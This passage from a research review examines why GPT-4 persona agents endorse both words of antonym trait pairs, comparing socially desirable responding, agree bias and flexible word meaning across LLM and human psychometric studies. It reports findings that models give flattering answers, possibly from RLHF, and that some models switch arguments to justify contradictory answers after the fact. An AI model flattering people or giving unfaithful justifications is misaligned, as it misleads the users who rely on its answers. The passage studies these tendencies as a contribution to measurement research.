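GPT-5, released in 2025, still describes itself in mostly desirable terms. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports its average Big Five scores over 20 runs in which it was given no character description. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness, compared with a human average of 3.55, and 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66. Its neuroticism score was 2.11, almost one point below the human average. The exception was extraversion, a desirable trait on which GPT-5 scored 3.10 and people averaged 3.18.

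In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a method that reduces socially desirable answers in people also works on models. They used factorial surveys, in which respondents judge short descriptions of people or situations. The researcher varies several details at once, such as a job applicant's education, race and gender, and calculates how much each one changes the judgment. The purpose of such a survey is harder to guess than that of a direct question about prejudice, so people have less reason to hide their prejudices.

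Weeber and colleagues ran four such surveys with about 500 people each and 11 models. In one, the respondent was a landlord deciding whether to invite an applicant to view a property. People rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale than men who were not transgender. Most of the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) rated transgender women slightly higher. The contrast was clearest in the largest Llama model, which was about as negative as people were before this training and slightly positive afterwards.

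Despite the favourable ratings, familiar negative stereotypes reappeared when Weeber and colleagues gave the models a multiple-choice test and a text-continuation test. They therefore suggest that words such as "trans" prompt the approving answers that models learned in later training. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not train any models themselves. The Mistral model is a counterexample, since it favoured transgender applicants even before instruction tuning.

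If Weeber and colleagues are right, a single word can elicit a desirable answer even when the survey's purpose is hard to recognise. This would fit Mercer and colleagues' one-word prompts better than an explanation that requires the model to recognise a whole questionnaire. But the models in the factorial surveys judged other people rather than playing a character, and Weeber and colleagues did not test opposite trait words.

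### From average scores to single words

This evidence makes a general tendency towards desirable answers quite plausible, but it leaves the last step, choosing the favourable sense of each word, almost untested. An agent can get a higher conscientiousness score by giving "thorough" a 5 and "lazy" a 1, with both words keeping their ordinary meanings. The shift in scores shows that A matters in Leising and colleagues' equation. It does not show whether a₁ + a₂ is above zero for "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", which the view needs to explain double endorsement.

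The pull towards desirable answers also doesn't explain why GPT-4 accepted the word "impressionable" in the first place, though it does explain why GPT-4 might choose the word's better sense once it was going to accept it. "Impressionable" is often a mild criticism of people who are too easily led, and "docile" can be one too. A respondent who wanted to look good could deny being impressionable and accept "unimpressionable", which would produce two flattering answers and a high consistency score.

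The closest evidence on favourable readings comes from a different task. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences. It correctly identified every high trait but at most 40% of low traits. *PACIFIC* attributes this to RLHF, which may lead a model to treat a low score, such as a preference for routine over new experiences, as a fault. The model did much better when it inferred traits from abstract answer choices instead of judging a user directly. Avoiding an unflattering conclusion about a person resembles positive reframing, but the model did not have to find a flattering sense for an unflattering word.

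Desirable answers may also be accurate for the character. Mercer and colleagues' biographies were mostly favourable, so a model that followed them would often portray someone fairly pleasant. High scores for kindness and diligence would then reflect the biographies, not necessarily any distortion in the answers. This objection is weaker against Petrov and colleagues' results with demographic personas, which could be checked against real people.

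But a pleasant biography can't explain the contradiction. Lee Scott may well be motivated and disciplined, and a model that rates him highly on both is portraying him correctly. He still can't be both easily influenced and hard to influence in the same sense.

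## The view that agents tend to agree whatever the item says

GPT-4 accepted a mildly critical word like "impressionable", which socially desirable responding does not easily explain. A tendency to agree with any adjective would easily explain this, without requiring the model to recognise a personality test or pick out the flattering sense of a word.

In the equation for two exact opposites, with ratings from −4 to +4, agree bias is a constant b that the respondent adds to every answer:

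Y₁ + Y₂ = (a₁ + a₂) × A + 2b + error

Socially desirable responding raises an agent's rating of "kind" and lowers its rating of "unkind", whereas a tendency to agree raises both. An agent that tends to agree should therefore give conflicting ratings on all kinds of pairs, including those in which one word is an insult. Almost all the evidence for this tendency comes from personality statements, not from pairs of trait words.

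### Measuring agree bias

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with no persona. They reversed the answers to reverse-keyed items in the usual way and then calculated

agree bias = average score on forward-keyed items − average score on reverse-keyed items

Suppose a respondent rates two statements about being outgoing 4 and 5, and two about being reserved 4 and 3. After reversal, the last two ratings become 2 and 3. The averages are 4.5 and 2.5, so the agree bias is 2. A consistent extravert who answered 4, 5, 2 and 1 would score 0, and a program that always answered 5 would score 4. The measure mostly does not detect self-flattery, because someone who claimed every good trait and denied every bad one would also score about 0, as long as the forward-keyed items were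 compliments and the reverse-keyed items were equally strong criticisms.

Among about a million people who took the questionnaire online, the average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of the human scores, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Sühr and colleagues thought that RLHF might be responsible, because human raters may prefer models that agree with them. If so, agree bias and flattery could come from the same training.

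These values are from 2023 models, but GPT-4 also produced the antonym result, so the sizes of the two effects are worth comparing. An agree bias of 0.6 means GPT-4 added about 0.3 points to each answer on a five-point scale, equivalent to 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. Under the reconstructed formula for the consistency score, adding b points to both ratings of a perfectly mirrored pair lowers the score by b/4, so a shift of 0.6 would lower it from 1 to 0.85.

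That is close to the actual average of 0.812, so a mild agree bias could explain much of the agents' general inconsistency, although random errors could too. A bias that mild cannot explain the score of 0.309 for "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", which requires an average shift of about 2.8 points, over four times GPT-4's shift on ordinary statements.

### Fifty-six models compared with people

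The largest study of response bias is *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff. It tested 56 models, ten of them commercial, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The models completed 29 instruments: the five scales of a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. The study compared them with 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 on risk. In the main condition, each item had its own prompt.

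Meyer and colleagues wrote an answer as

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level on the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans towards the top of the scale and negative for one who leans towards the bottom. If F and R are the average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, then

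θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

For example, the questionnaire measures neuroticism with items such as "I worry about things" and reverse-scored items such as "I keep my cool". A model that averages 4 on the first kind and 2 on the second has a θ of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a θ of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

People who agreed with the worried statements tended to disagree with the calm ones. The correlation between F and R was −0.82 for neuroticism, and between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits. For the models, the correlation was positive on every trait, from 0.61 to 0.81, so a model that agreed with one kind of statement usually agreed with its opposite too. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations were still 0.55 to 0.74 without them.

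If r is this correlation, response bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the stable differences between respondents. That is 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people. The percentages for models describe how they differ from one another, not how much of any one model's answer is determined by bias.

The same bias made the models' profiles differ between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, while the average human profile hardly changed. On Meyer and colleagues' index of this bias, the average human scored 0.09, while the models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. Commercial models averaged 0.23 and open models 0.48. The bias was also smaller on the personality scales (0.30) than on the risk instruments (0.51).

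The models' bias differs less from that of single respondents than from the average of thousands of people, because averaging hides individual biases. The commercial models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant.

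Response bias can also make a poor test look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models' answers was between 0.85 and 0.96. On instruments evenly balanced between forward- and reverse-keyed items, their answers barely correlated, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task.

Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with the view that agents simply agree. Meyer and colleagues therefore rejected plain acquiescence as the general explanation. They also rejected social desirability, because a model that describes itself as calm and not worried shifts θ rather than b.

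That second argument works for ordinary questionnaires but not for pairs like "impressionable" and "unimpressionable". Flattery raises both ratings in such a pair, just as a positive b would, so the formulas can't distinguish flattery from agreement.

### Negation and the pull towards yes or no

Models might also contradict themselves because they overlook negation. A model that ignored the "un-" in "unimpressionable" would in effect rate "impressionable" twice. But in the 56-model study, leaving out the negated items changed the correlations only slightly, by −0.03 to +0.08. In the Barratt scale of impulsiveness, one of the risk questionnaires, only one of the 30 items contains an explicit negation.

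Models also seem to handle negative prefixes better than the word "not". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about simple inferences, such as whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there. The models were right 52.3% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 78.5% and 17.5%.

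Part of the gap may come from ambiguity, because "Is it not correct that...?" can seem to invite a yes. "Incorrect" is also a common word, so the result may not extend to rare ones like "unimpressionable". Still, the result gives little reason to think a capable model would routinely miss the prefix "un-".

Negation was not the main problem in that study either. On questions without negation, only ten of the 29 models beat chance both when the right answer was yes and when it was no. The rest mostly favoured one answer, but which one varied between models. Over the whole test, Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards no and Sonnet 4.6 slightly towards yes.

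Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly for a bias towards agreeing and found something closer to a tendency to disagree. Five models classified passages from legal texts, first by choosing between two named options and then by answering yes or no about the first option. On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the first task, but said yes to it only 1,417 times in the second.

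Braun concluded that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts fit a tendency to reject the proposed option at least as well. When the question was whether GPT-4o disagreed with the first option, so that "no" meant accepting it, the model answered "no" 1,476 times, again far below 2,129. Under either explanation, these models did not tend to agree. Legal classification differs greatly from describing a character, but the result makes it risky to assume that a model agrees by default in every format.

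### How a model can justify both answers

A model can produce a good argument for each of two contradictory answers even when nobody's reputation is at stake, so the favourable explanations, which seem to be the best evidence for flattery, may not show it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 instruction-tuned or reasoning models and one base model on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. The two questions were asked in separate prompts, as GPT-4's antonyms were, and each model answered every question ten times.

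One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the first, it argued correctly that a river in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of a place in the Southern Hemisphere. For the second, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Arcuschin and colleagues call this switching arguments.

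When GPT-4 explains its answers for "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", it changes the standard between prompts so that each answer seems reasonable. The geography questions show that this can happen even when there is no favourable meaning to choose.

Systematic contradictions of this kind were uncommon, though. GPT-4o mini produced them on 13.5% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on only 0.04%. The cause is also uncertain, since a change of wording may lead a model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues favour after-the-fact justification as the explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias in models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

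Those models reasoned before answering, whereas GPT-4's agents gave the rating first. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) proposes that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates whatever explanation makes that answer most likely.

### Why the word still matters

A tendency to agree can't fully explain the ratings, because every agent gave the same rating, almost certainly a rejection, to "homicidal" and a few similar words. Models' ratings of single words also depend heavily on the word. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and concreteness. Differences between words that all the models shared accounted for 32.1% of the variation on average, and a model's own treatment of particular words accounted for another 16.9%. The models were rating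 the words themselves rather than a character, but the results are still far from what a uniform habit of giving high ratings would produce.

This objection does not rule out a milder bias towards agreeing. If the bias added one point to every rating, a very low rating would still be a rejection, but a neutral rating would become agreement. GPT-4 might therefore have rejected "homicidal" because of its meaning and accepted "impressionable" because the biography did not indicate whether it applied.

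But this version predicts that agents will also accept words for which the model's answer is uncertain, and most agents rejected "underogatory", which should have been an ideal candidate. An upward shift would also make agents less likely to deny both words in a pair, so the two lowest-scoring pairs count against this version. Mercer and colleagues' examples of double endorsement involve words that can be taken as compliments, and flattery explains these more easily than a general habit of agreeing does. Salecha and colleagues' reverse-keyed control also suggested that desirability affected GPT-4's answers more than agreement did, though agreement seemed to contribute.

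### From default models to characters

Most of this evidence comes from models answering as themselves. In the 56-model study, each model counted as one respondent, and bias explained most of the differences between models. Mercer and colleagues' 310 agents all ran on GPT-4. If GPT-4 has a constant bias, all the agents share it, so it can't explain how they differ. The figure of 81% to 90% therefore does not apply to a population of characters played by one model.

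The recognisable personality structure in the agents' adjective ratings does not rule out a shared bias. Before the factor analysis, Mercer and colleagues standardised each agent's ratings to allow for differences in how agents used the scale. This would have removed any constant tendency to agree from the data.

Sühr and colleagues tested personas using 100 short descriptions from PersonaChat and a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. In human data, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items fall at opposite ends of the same factor. GPT-4's personas showed this separation only to a limited extent, and those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not show it. A constant bias could not have caused this, because it would have shifted every persona's answers equally and left the correlations unchanged. Perhaps some personas tended to agree more than others, or the models did not treat the items as opposites.

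More recent simulated respondents have shown a different response style. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, models playing survey respondents chose the midpoint of the scale more often than people did and the ends less often. Their answers also varied less from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for people. Favouring the middle of the scale would make double endorsement less likely, since two neutral ratings don't conflict.

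Detailed personal information can bring a model's answers closer to people's, but it doesn't make them fully human. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated real people from varying amounts of their survey data. Richer and more relevant data improved the match with those people's Big Five answers, but in one set of comparisons, more than half of the items related to their traits differently in the simulations than in the human data.

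A general response bias probably matters most for traits that the persona doesn't specify. Lee Scott's biography describes him as disciplined, which gives the model reason to reject "undisciplined". It doesn't mention whether he is easily influenced, so GPT-4's default tendencies can have more effect on its answers about both that trait and its opposite.

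## The view that trait words are flexible and that people also claim opposites

Both ratings in a double endorsement can be right if the agent uses the two words to describe different things. Lee Scott might learn quickly from a coach and still ignore friends who want him to skip training. Someone who knew him could call him impressionable for the first reason and unimpressionable for the second, without flattering him. This differs from explanations based on socially desirable responding or agree bias, in which double endorsement is a distortion. Those explanations rest on the assumption that the character is either easily influenced or not, so at least one of the ratings must be wrong.

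The equation for two exact opposites assumed that both words measure the same trait, T, which is why T dropped out of the sum. Suppose instead that "impressionable" measures readiness to learn (T₁) and "unimpressionable" measures resistance to pressure (T₂). Then nothing cancels, and without any flattery or agree bias the sum is

Y₁ + Y₂ = T₁ + T₂ + error

For a character at +3 on the first trait and +2 on the second, the accurate ratings on the nine-point scale are 8 and 7. The reconstructed formula gives these ratings a consistency score of 0.375, not far above the agents' average of 0.309 for this pair.

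Almost all the evidence for this view comes from research on people, and most of it concerns contrasting words such as "serious" and "carefree" rather than strict opposites.

### Description and evaluation

In 1967 the psychologist Dean Peabody argued that a trait word usually both describes someone's behaviour and evaluates it. He thought that researchers had overemphasised evaluation, and he returned to the dispute in *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception* (1970). *Gender stereotypes in leadership* (Tremmel and Wahl, 2023) illustrates his distinction with four words about money, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows apply the same distinction to being influenced.

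| Behaviour | Favourable word | Unfavourable word |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little | thrifty | stingy |
| Spends a lot | generous | extravagant |
| Is easily influenced | open-minded | gullible |
| Is hard to influence | steadfast | stubborn |

"Thrifty" and "generous" describe opposite behaviour, but both are compliments. "Impressionable", meaning easily influenced, is harder to classify. In everyday use it is closer to "gullible" than to "open-minded", but a sympathetic reader can take it either way. GPT-4's agents took it as "open-minded" and "unimpressionable" as "steadfast". "Docile" can also be favourable or unfavourable. It comes from the Latin verb for "teach" and once meant teachable, but now more often suggests submissiveness.

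Peabody turned the distinction into a measure of how favourably people view someone without asking them directly. Respondents rate the person on one scale from "extravagant" (−3) to "thrifty" (+3) and on another from "stingy" (−3) to "generous" (+3). If R₁ and R₂ are the two ratings, simple arithmetic separates the two components:

evaluation = (R₁ + R₂) / 2

thriftiness = (R₁ − R₂) / 2

Ratings of +2 on both scales give an evaluation of 2 and a thriftiness of 0, so the respondent likes the person but has revealed nothing about their spending. Ratings of +2 on the first scale and −2 on the second, meaning thrifty and stingy, give an evaluation of 0 and a thriftiness of 2.

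If someone describes a person as both thrifty and generous, Peabody's method treats this as a sign of a favourable attitude. Mercer and colleagues similarly treated accepting both opposites as a sign of socially desirable responding. Because trait words are flexible, an agent can accept both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" without contradicting itself, but flattery may still have determined which sense of each word it used.

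Many traits don't have favourable words at both ends. For example, a compliment that means "unkind" is hard to think of. Peabody left out the adjectives for which he could not separate description from evaluation, and he had to find a way to bring back words about achievement and affiliation in his follow-up, *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984). This fits the agents' results, since the agents contradicted themselves on only a minority of pairs.

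People also largely agree on whether most trait words are favourable. In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language* (Leistner, Hommel and colleagues, 2025), people rated the desirability of 876 German words that others had used to describe themselves and people they knew. The ratings formed a favourable and an unfavourable cluster. The average ratings, each based on about 15 raters, had a reliability of 0.98, so raters largely agreed about which words were favourable. GPT-4o's ratings were close to the human ones, which suggests that a model can recognise whether a word is a compliment.

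Some trait words are rated favourably on one question and unfavourably on another. *An English list of trait words* compared ratings of how positive a word is with ratings of how socially desirable the trait is. Raters found "guarded", "controlled" and "eccentric" mildly positive but socially undesirable. Only eight words on the list changed sign like this. If evaluation is that stable for most words, flexibility can explain contradictions on a few antonym pairs but not a general habit of accepting opposites.

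### Flattering definitions

People also disagree about what behaviour a trait word refers to, and they tend to choose the meaning that favours them. In 1989 David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg found that self-ratings are more self-serving when a trait can cover many kinds of behaviour. For instance, people typically think they are better than others at driving, but not at parallel parking. A fast driver and a cautious one can each define good driving by what they do well, but there are few ways to define good parallel parking.

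Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) regard such definitions as crucial to people's inflated views of themselves. They cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average. McElwee and Dunning (1995), in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, found the same habit with the word "dominant", which is not obviously a compliment. People who called themselves dominant tended to associate the trait with its desirable forms rather than its undesirable ones.

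"Impressionable" seems broad enough for a respondent to accept it without embarrassment. It can refer to learning from a teacher, being moved by a film or giving in to bad company, and the respondent may be thinking mainly of the first. A language model has no self-esteem to protect, but it learned mostly from text written by people, who use such words in both kinder and harsher senses.

A flattering definition alone does not explain why someone would endorse both opposites, because the definition also has to change between the two questions. Someone who takes "impressionable" to mean open to new ideas should take "unimpressionable" to mean closed to them, and deny it. GPT-4 received the words in separate prompts, so the definition could easily change. But an agent could also have read "impressionable" as "gullible" and "unimpressionable" as "closed-minded", and denied both. Flexible meanings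 allow either result, so something else has to explain why the agents' explanations were favourable both times.

### Serious, carefree, both or neither

People claim contrasting traits. In *Perceiving One's Own Traits and Others'*, Sande, Goethals and Radloff (1988) asked people to describe themselves and an acquaintance using pairs such as "serious" and "carefree". In three of the four experiments, participants could choose either trait, both or neither, and they chose "both" more often for themselves than for other people. Participants who instead rated each word separately also gave themselves higher combined ratings on the two traits than they gave others.

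Sande and colleagues also used a single scale from "serious" to "carefree". People placed themselves nearer the middle than they placed the acquaintance. This could mean either that they saw themselves as moderate or that they thought they had both traits, and the experiments with four options showed that they thought they had both. The same ambiguity affects ratings of 50 on the paired scales that Prama and colleagues gave to newer models.

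Sande and colleagues concluded that people see themselves as having rich and adaptable personalities. On this interpretation, people can draw on a trait when the situation calls for it, so being both serious and carefree is an advantage rather than a contradiction. Participants also described their own behaviour as less predictable than other people's. If people use trait words this way, an agent that accepts both words of a pair is answering much as a person would.

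### Locke and Horowitz's test with unfavourable words

Locke and Horowitz (1997), in *The Multifaceted Self Effect*, noticed that Sande and colleagues had taken nearly all the words in their original pairs from a 1973 study whose authors deliberately chose desirable traits. Only two of those 40 words had an average rating below neutral, so people who claimed both traits in a pair were usually claiming two desirable ones. Sande and colleagues had checked whether desirability mattered by comparing the more and less desirable halves of their words, but even the less desirable half was mostly favourable.

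Locke and Horowitz made new pairs from more than 400 adjectives that students in Michigan and London had rated for desirability on a nine-point scale. The words in each pair contrasted in meaning but differed by no more than half a point in desirability. They selected five pairs at each of six levels, from very desirable to very undesirable. In Study 1, 96 American undergraduates described themselves and an acquaintance on the 30 pairs, choosing one trait, the other, both or neither. Locke and Horowitz counted a single choice as one trait and "both" as two.

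The students claimed more traits for themselves than for the acquaintance, as before, but the surplus depended on the kind of word:

| Desirability of the pair | Examples | t | Surplus in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | ambitious and easy-going, humble and bold | 7.23 | 0.74 |
| Neutral | cautious and carefree, docile and dominant | 4.89 | 0.50 |
| Undesirable | meek and demanding, vain and insecure | 0.46 | 0.05 |

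The t value is the average surplus divided by its standard error, so chance alone could produce a value near zero. The last column, calculated from t and the number of students, shows the surplus relative to how much it varied between students. If people simply saw themselves as having many sides, they should also have described themselves as both meek and demanding more often than they described others that way, but they didn't.

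The surplus on neutral pairs may not support Sande and colleagues, because a student who accepted a supposedly neutral word usually regarded it as a mild compliment. In the students' own desirability ratings, where 5 was the neutral point, the neutral words they had claimed averaged 5.43 and those they had not claimed averaged 4.73.

This is the closest human parallel to positive reframing, and it has the same weakness as the agents' explanations. The students rated the words' desirability after describing themselves, so some may have come to like a word because they had just applied it to themselves.

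Study 2 extended the comparison by having 97 students each describe themselves, two people they liked and two they disliked. In each pair, the student knew one person well and the other as an acquaintance. Students gave more desirable traits and fewer undesirable ones to the people they liked than to those they disliked. The number of traits they gave disliked people hardly depended on how desirable the traits were.

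The students' answers about their friends show that respondents can apply contrasting compliments to someone else. GPT-4 was likewise describing a character, so a tendency to portray that character favourably (the A in Leising and colleagues' equation) could explain its double endorsement even if the model has no self-image.

Across both studies, the students claimed 75% of the very desirable traits and 25% of the very undesirable ones. They therefore accepted an average of 1.5 words per very desirable pair, so they must have accepted both words in at least half of those pairs, because any other answer adds at most one word. By the same reasoning, they must have rejected both words in at least half of the very undesirable pairs. People therefore often accept both of two contrasting words when they are equally flattering, and reject both when they are equally unflattering.

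Differences by mood support the same explanation. Students with signs of mild depression claimed 68% of the very desirable traits and 36% of the very undesirable ones, while the others claimed 81% and 20%. The two groups did not differ in the total number of traits they claimed, so those with signs of depression saw themselves as equally many-sided but less admirable.

Locke and Horowitz concluded that people's wish to see themselves and their friends in a favourable light explains the results better than a sense of being adaptable does. They also considered whether people might claim contrasting desirable traits because such traits vary more with the situation, but earlier research had found that people consider their own desirable traits less dependent on the situation than their undesirable ones.

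### How far people go when they rate each word separately

The agents rated the two words in each pair separately, which differs from choosing "both" from a list. Locke's later study, *Are Descriptions of the Self More Complex Than Descriptions of Others?*, also used separate ratings. In one condition, 93 students marked how well each word described them on an 86-millimetre line from "not at all" to "very much". The words came from 10 desirable and 10 undesirable pairs. Locke added the two marks for each pair, so perfectly mirrored answers would total 86.

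On desirable pairs, the students' ratings of themselves totalled 112 on average, compared with 102 for an acquaintance. On undesirable pairs, the totals were about 74 and 73, which was not a significant difference, so the extra claims again appeared only for desirable words.

Converted to a nine-point scale, these totals can be roughly compared with the ratings of GPT-4's agents. The students gave themselves an average of about 6.2 on each desirable word, 1.2 points above a mirrored answer. Agents that accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" averaged about 2.8 points above it. The agents therefore seem to have exceeded a mirrored answer by more than twice as much as the students did, on a pair of words that contradict each other more directly.

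The comparison favours the students in two ways, though. Their average covers ten pairs, whereas Mercer and colleagues singled out "impressionable" because it had one of the lowest scores among 342 pairs. When the students' marks are added up, those who accepted both words also offset those who denied both, while the consistency score counts both responses as contradictions. Some students may have contradicted themselves on particular pairs as badly as the agents did.

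### Human-like and desirable at once

Mercer and colleagues' agents could be answering as people do and still be giving socially desirable answers. Locke and Horowitz's research suggests that people accept contrasting traits largely because both are flattering. If GPT-4 learned to describe people from human writing, it could have learned this habit along with the vocabulary. Evidence that people do the same would then make double endorsement less strange, but would not show that the agents' answers are accurate.

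The human studies still don't settle whether people would accept the same pairs. Locke and Horowitz point out that their contrasting words were not true opposites, since a student could claim to be both humble and bold without contradiction. They thought people might be more reluctant to accept two words that exclude each other, and that equally desirable true opposites would be hard to find. "Impressionable" and "unimpressionable" differ only by a prefix, so a person who saw them side by side would probably notice the conflict.

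In their norms, the pair "docile" and "dominant" fell between 4 and 5 on the nine-point desirability scale, slightly below neutral, so people would be expected to claim "docile" less readily than a favourable word. An agent that accepts it either interprets the word more favourably than most people do or isn't responding to its desirability. Both studies relied on American students, and Locke and Horowitz warn that people in cultures that value modesty more, such as Japan's, may answer differently.

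This view still needs to be tested against human ratings of the same 342 pairs, scored in the same way and ideally with the two words far apart in the list. If people also averaged about 0.3 on "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", the agents' contradiction would match human usage, whereas if people averaged 0.8, it would be a fault of the simulation.

Older data could narrow the range. Norman (1967), in *2800 Personality Trait Descriptors*, asked University of Michigan students which of 2,800 terms applied to themselves and to others. Such data cover one word at a time, but they can still imply a minimum share of people who accept both opposites. If 70% of a group accept one word and 60% of the same group accept its opposite, at least 30% must accept both. If the two figures add up to less than 100%, the minimum is zero, since the people who accept one word may all deny the other.

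### When the respondent does not know the word

Some apparent contradictions may come from misunderstanding a word rather than from flattery or flexible meanings. Many fluent English speakers have never seen "indocile", which means hard to teach or discipline, and the prefix "in-" does not always mean "not", since "inflammable" means the same as "flammable". A respondent who recognised only "docile" in "indocile" would rate both words alike and receive a low consistency score, whether they accepted both or denied both. The agents seem to have made this kind of mistake when they rejected both "derogatory" and "underogatory".

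Norman's project shows why test developers worry about such words. His team began with roughly 40,000 dictionary terms for human characteristics and removed those that were archaic, obscure or excessively vague. He thought that keeping the most obscure ones would make the list virtually useless for scientific description. The team then presented the remaining 2,800 to students, partly to find out which ones they knew. *The prediction of semantic consistency in self-descriptions* showed, through an experiment with dictionary definitions, that unfamiliar words also cause some of the inconsistency in people's answers.

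Mercer and colleagues count "docile" and "indocile" as a case of positive reframing, but they don't quote the agents' explanations for that pair. If the agents justified "indocile" by describing an independent character, they understood the word. If they described a gentle and cooperative one, they misread it as "docile", and the pair isn't evidence of reframing.

"Unimpressionable" is uncommon too, but misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the agents' answers. They reasonably defined the word as steadfast and not easily swayed. GPT-4 could evidently identify "unimpressionable" as the opposite of easily influenced, but it still accepted "impressionable" when asked about it separately.

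## What evidence would separate the three explanations

Socially desirable responding, agree bias and flexible meaning can each explain why an agent accepts both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", so more pairs like this one would not help distinguish them. But the three explanations predict different answers on other kinds of pair, and different effects from changing the question. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on opposite trait words with agents playing characters. The closest evidence comes from ordinary survey questions and from models describing themselves.

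### Four kinds of pair

The two words in a pair can both be favourable, both neutral or both unfavourable, or one can be favourable and the other unfavourable. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Pair | Example | Socially desirable responding | Agree bias | Flexible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | thrifty, generous | Accepts both | Both ratings rise | Accepts both if the words are loose |
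| Both neutral | cautious, carefree | No conflict | Both ratings rise | Accepts both if the words are loose |
| Both unfavourable | stingy, extravagant | Denies both | Both ratings rise | Accepts both if the words are loose |
| One good, one bad | kind, unkind | Accepts the good word, denies the bad one | Both ratings rise | Accepts both if the words are loose |

A loose word can refer to many kinds of behaviour. "Generous" may concern money, time or praise, while "punctual" is much narrower.

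Pairs of opposite words that are both unfavourable, such as "stingy" and "extravagant", are the most informative. If GPT-4 flatters its characters, they should deny being either, whereas a tendency to agree would raise both ratings. Pairs with narrow meanings, such as "punctual" and "unpunctual", can then separate a tendency to agree, which would again raise both ratings, from flexible meaning, which should have little effect because these words leave little room for two senses.

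Flexible meanings can also lead an agent to deny both words, so the best test of this explanation is whether conflicting answers depend on how loose the words' meanings are rather than on how flattering the words are.

Asking an agent to describe other people could help separate flattery from the other two explanations. Lee Scott, for example, could rate a training partner he admires and a rival he dislikes. If flexible meaning is the cause, he should accept both opposites for both people when the words are loosely defined. A tendency to agree would also affect both ratings. Flattery should mostly benefit the training partner, much as the students in Locke and Horowitz's study gave more compliments to people they liked.

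The biography needs to clearly present the rival as disliked, because models may flatter other people by default. The model in *PACIFIC* seems to have done this when it inferred users' traits.

### A signed sum instead of a consistency score

The consistency score gives double endorsement and double denial the same value, so it can't test most of these predictions. A simple alternative keeps the sign:

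S = r₁ + r₂ − 10

S is positive if the agent leans towards accepting both words, negative if it leans towards denying both, and zero if the ratings are equal and opposite. The following analysis, which is a new proposal and not a published method, compares S with how desirable the two words are.

Suppose that flattery changes a rating by f points for each point of the word's desirability, and that agree bias adds b points to every rating. For exact opposites, the earlier equations then become

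S = 2b + 2f × D + error

where D is the average desirability of the two words. On a graph of S against D, the height of the line at D = 0 estimates agree bias and its slope estimates socially desirable responding. The following ratings and desirability values are invented:

| Pair | Desirability of each word | Ratings | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thrifty, generous | +2, +2 | 8, 7 | +2 | +5 |
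| cautious, carefree | 0, 0 | 6, 5 | 0 | +1 |
| stingy, extravagant | −2, −2 | 4, 3 | −2 | −3 |
| kind, unkind | +2, −2 | 8, 3 | 0 | +1 |

All four pairs lie on the line S = 1 + 2D. The value of 1 at D = 0 means agree bias adds half a point to each rating. The slope of 2 means flattery adds one point to a rating for each point of the word's desirability. "Kind" and "unkind" show only the agree bias, because the effects of flattery on the two words cancel.

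Mercer and colleagues have published their agents' biographies and ratings, so anyone could run this analysis on the original data. A researcher would first have to deal with words that produce double denial for reasons other than desirability. For example, an agent that rates both "derogatory" and "underogatory" as "Extremely Inaccurate" has an S of −8, but it may have misunderstood the second word. Pairs such as "ladylike" and "unladylike" need separate analyses for male and female characters.

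Most of the 342 pairs probably consist of a compliment and an insult, such as "kind" and "unkind". Such pairs have a D near zero, so they would give a good estimate of agree bias but a poor one of the slope. The agents rated 1,710 adjectives, though, so a researcher could form new pairs from words that are opposite in meaning but similar in desirability, as Locke and Horowitz did.

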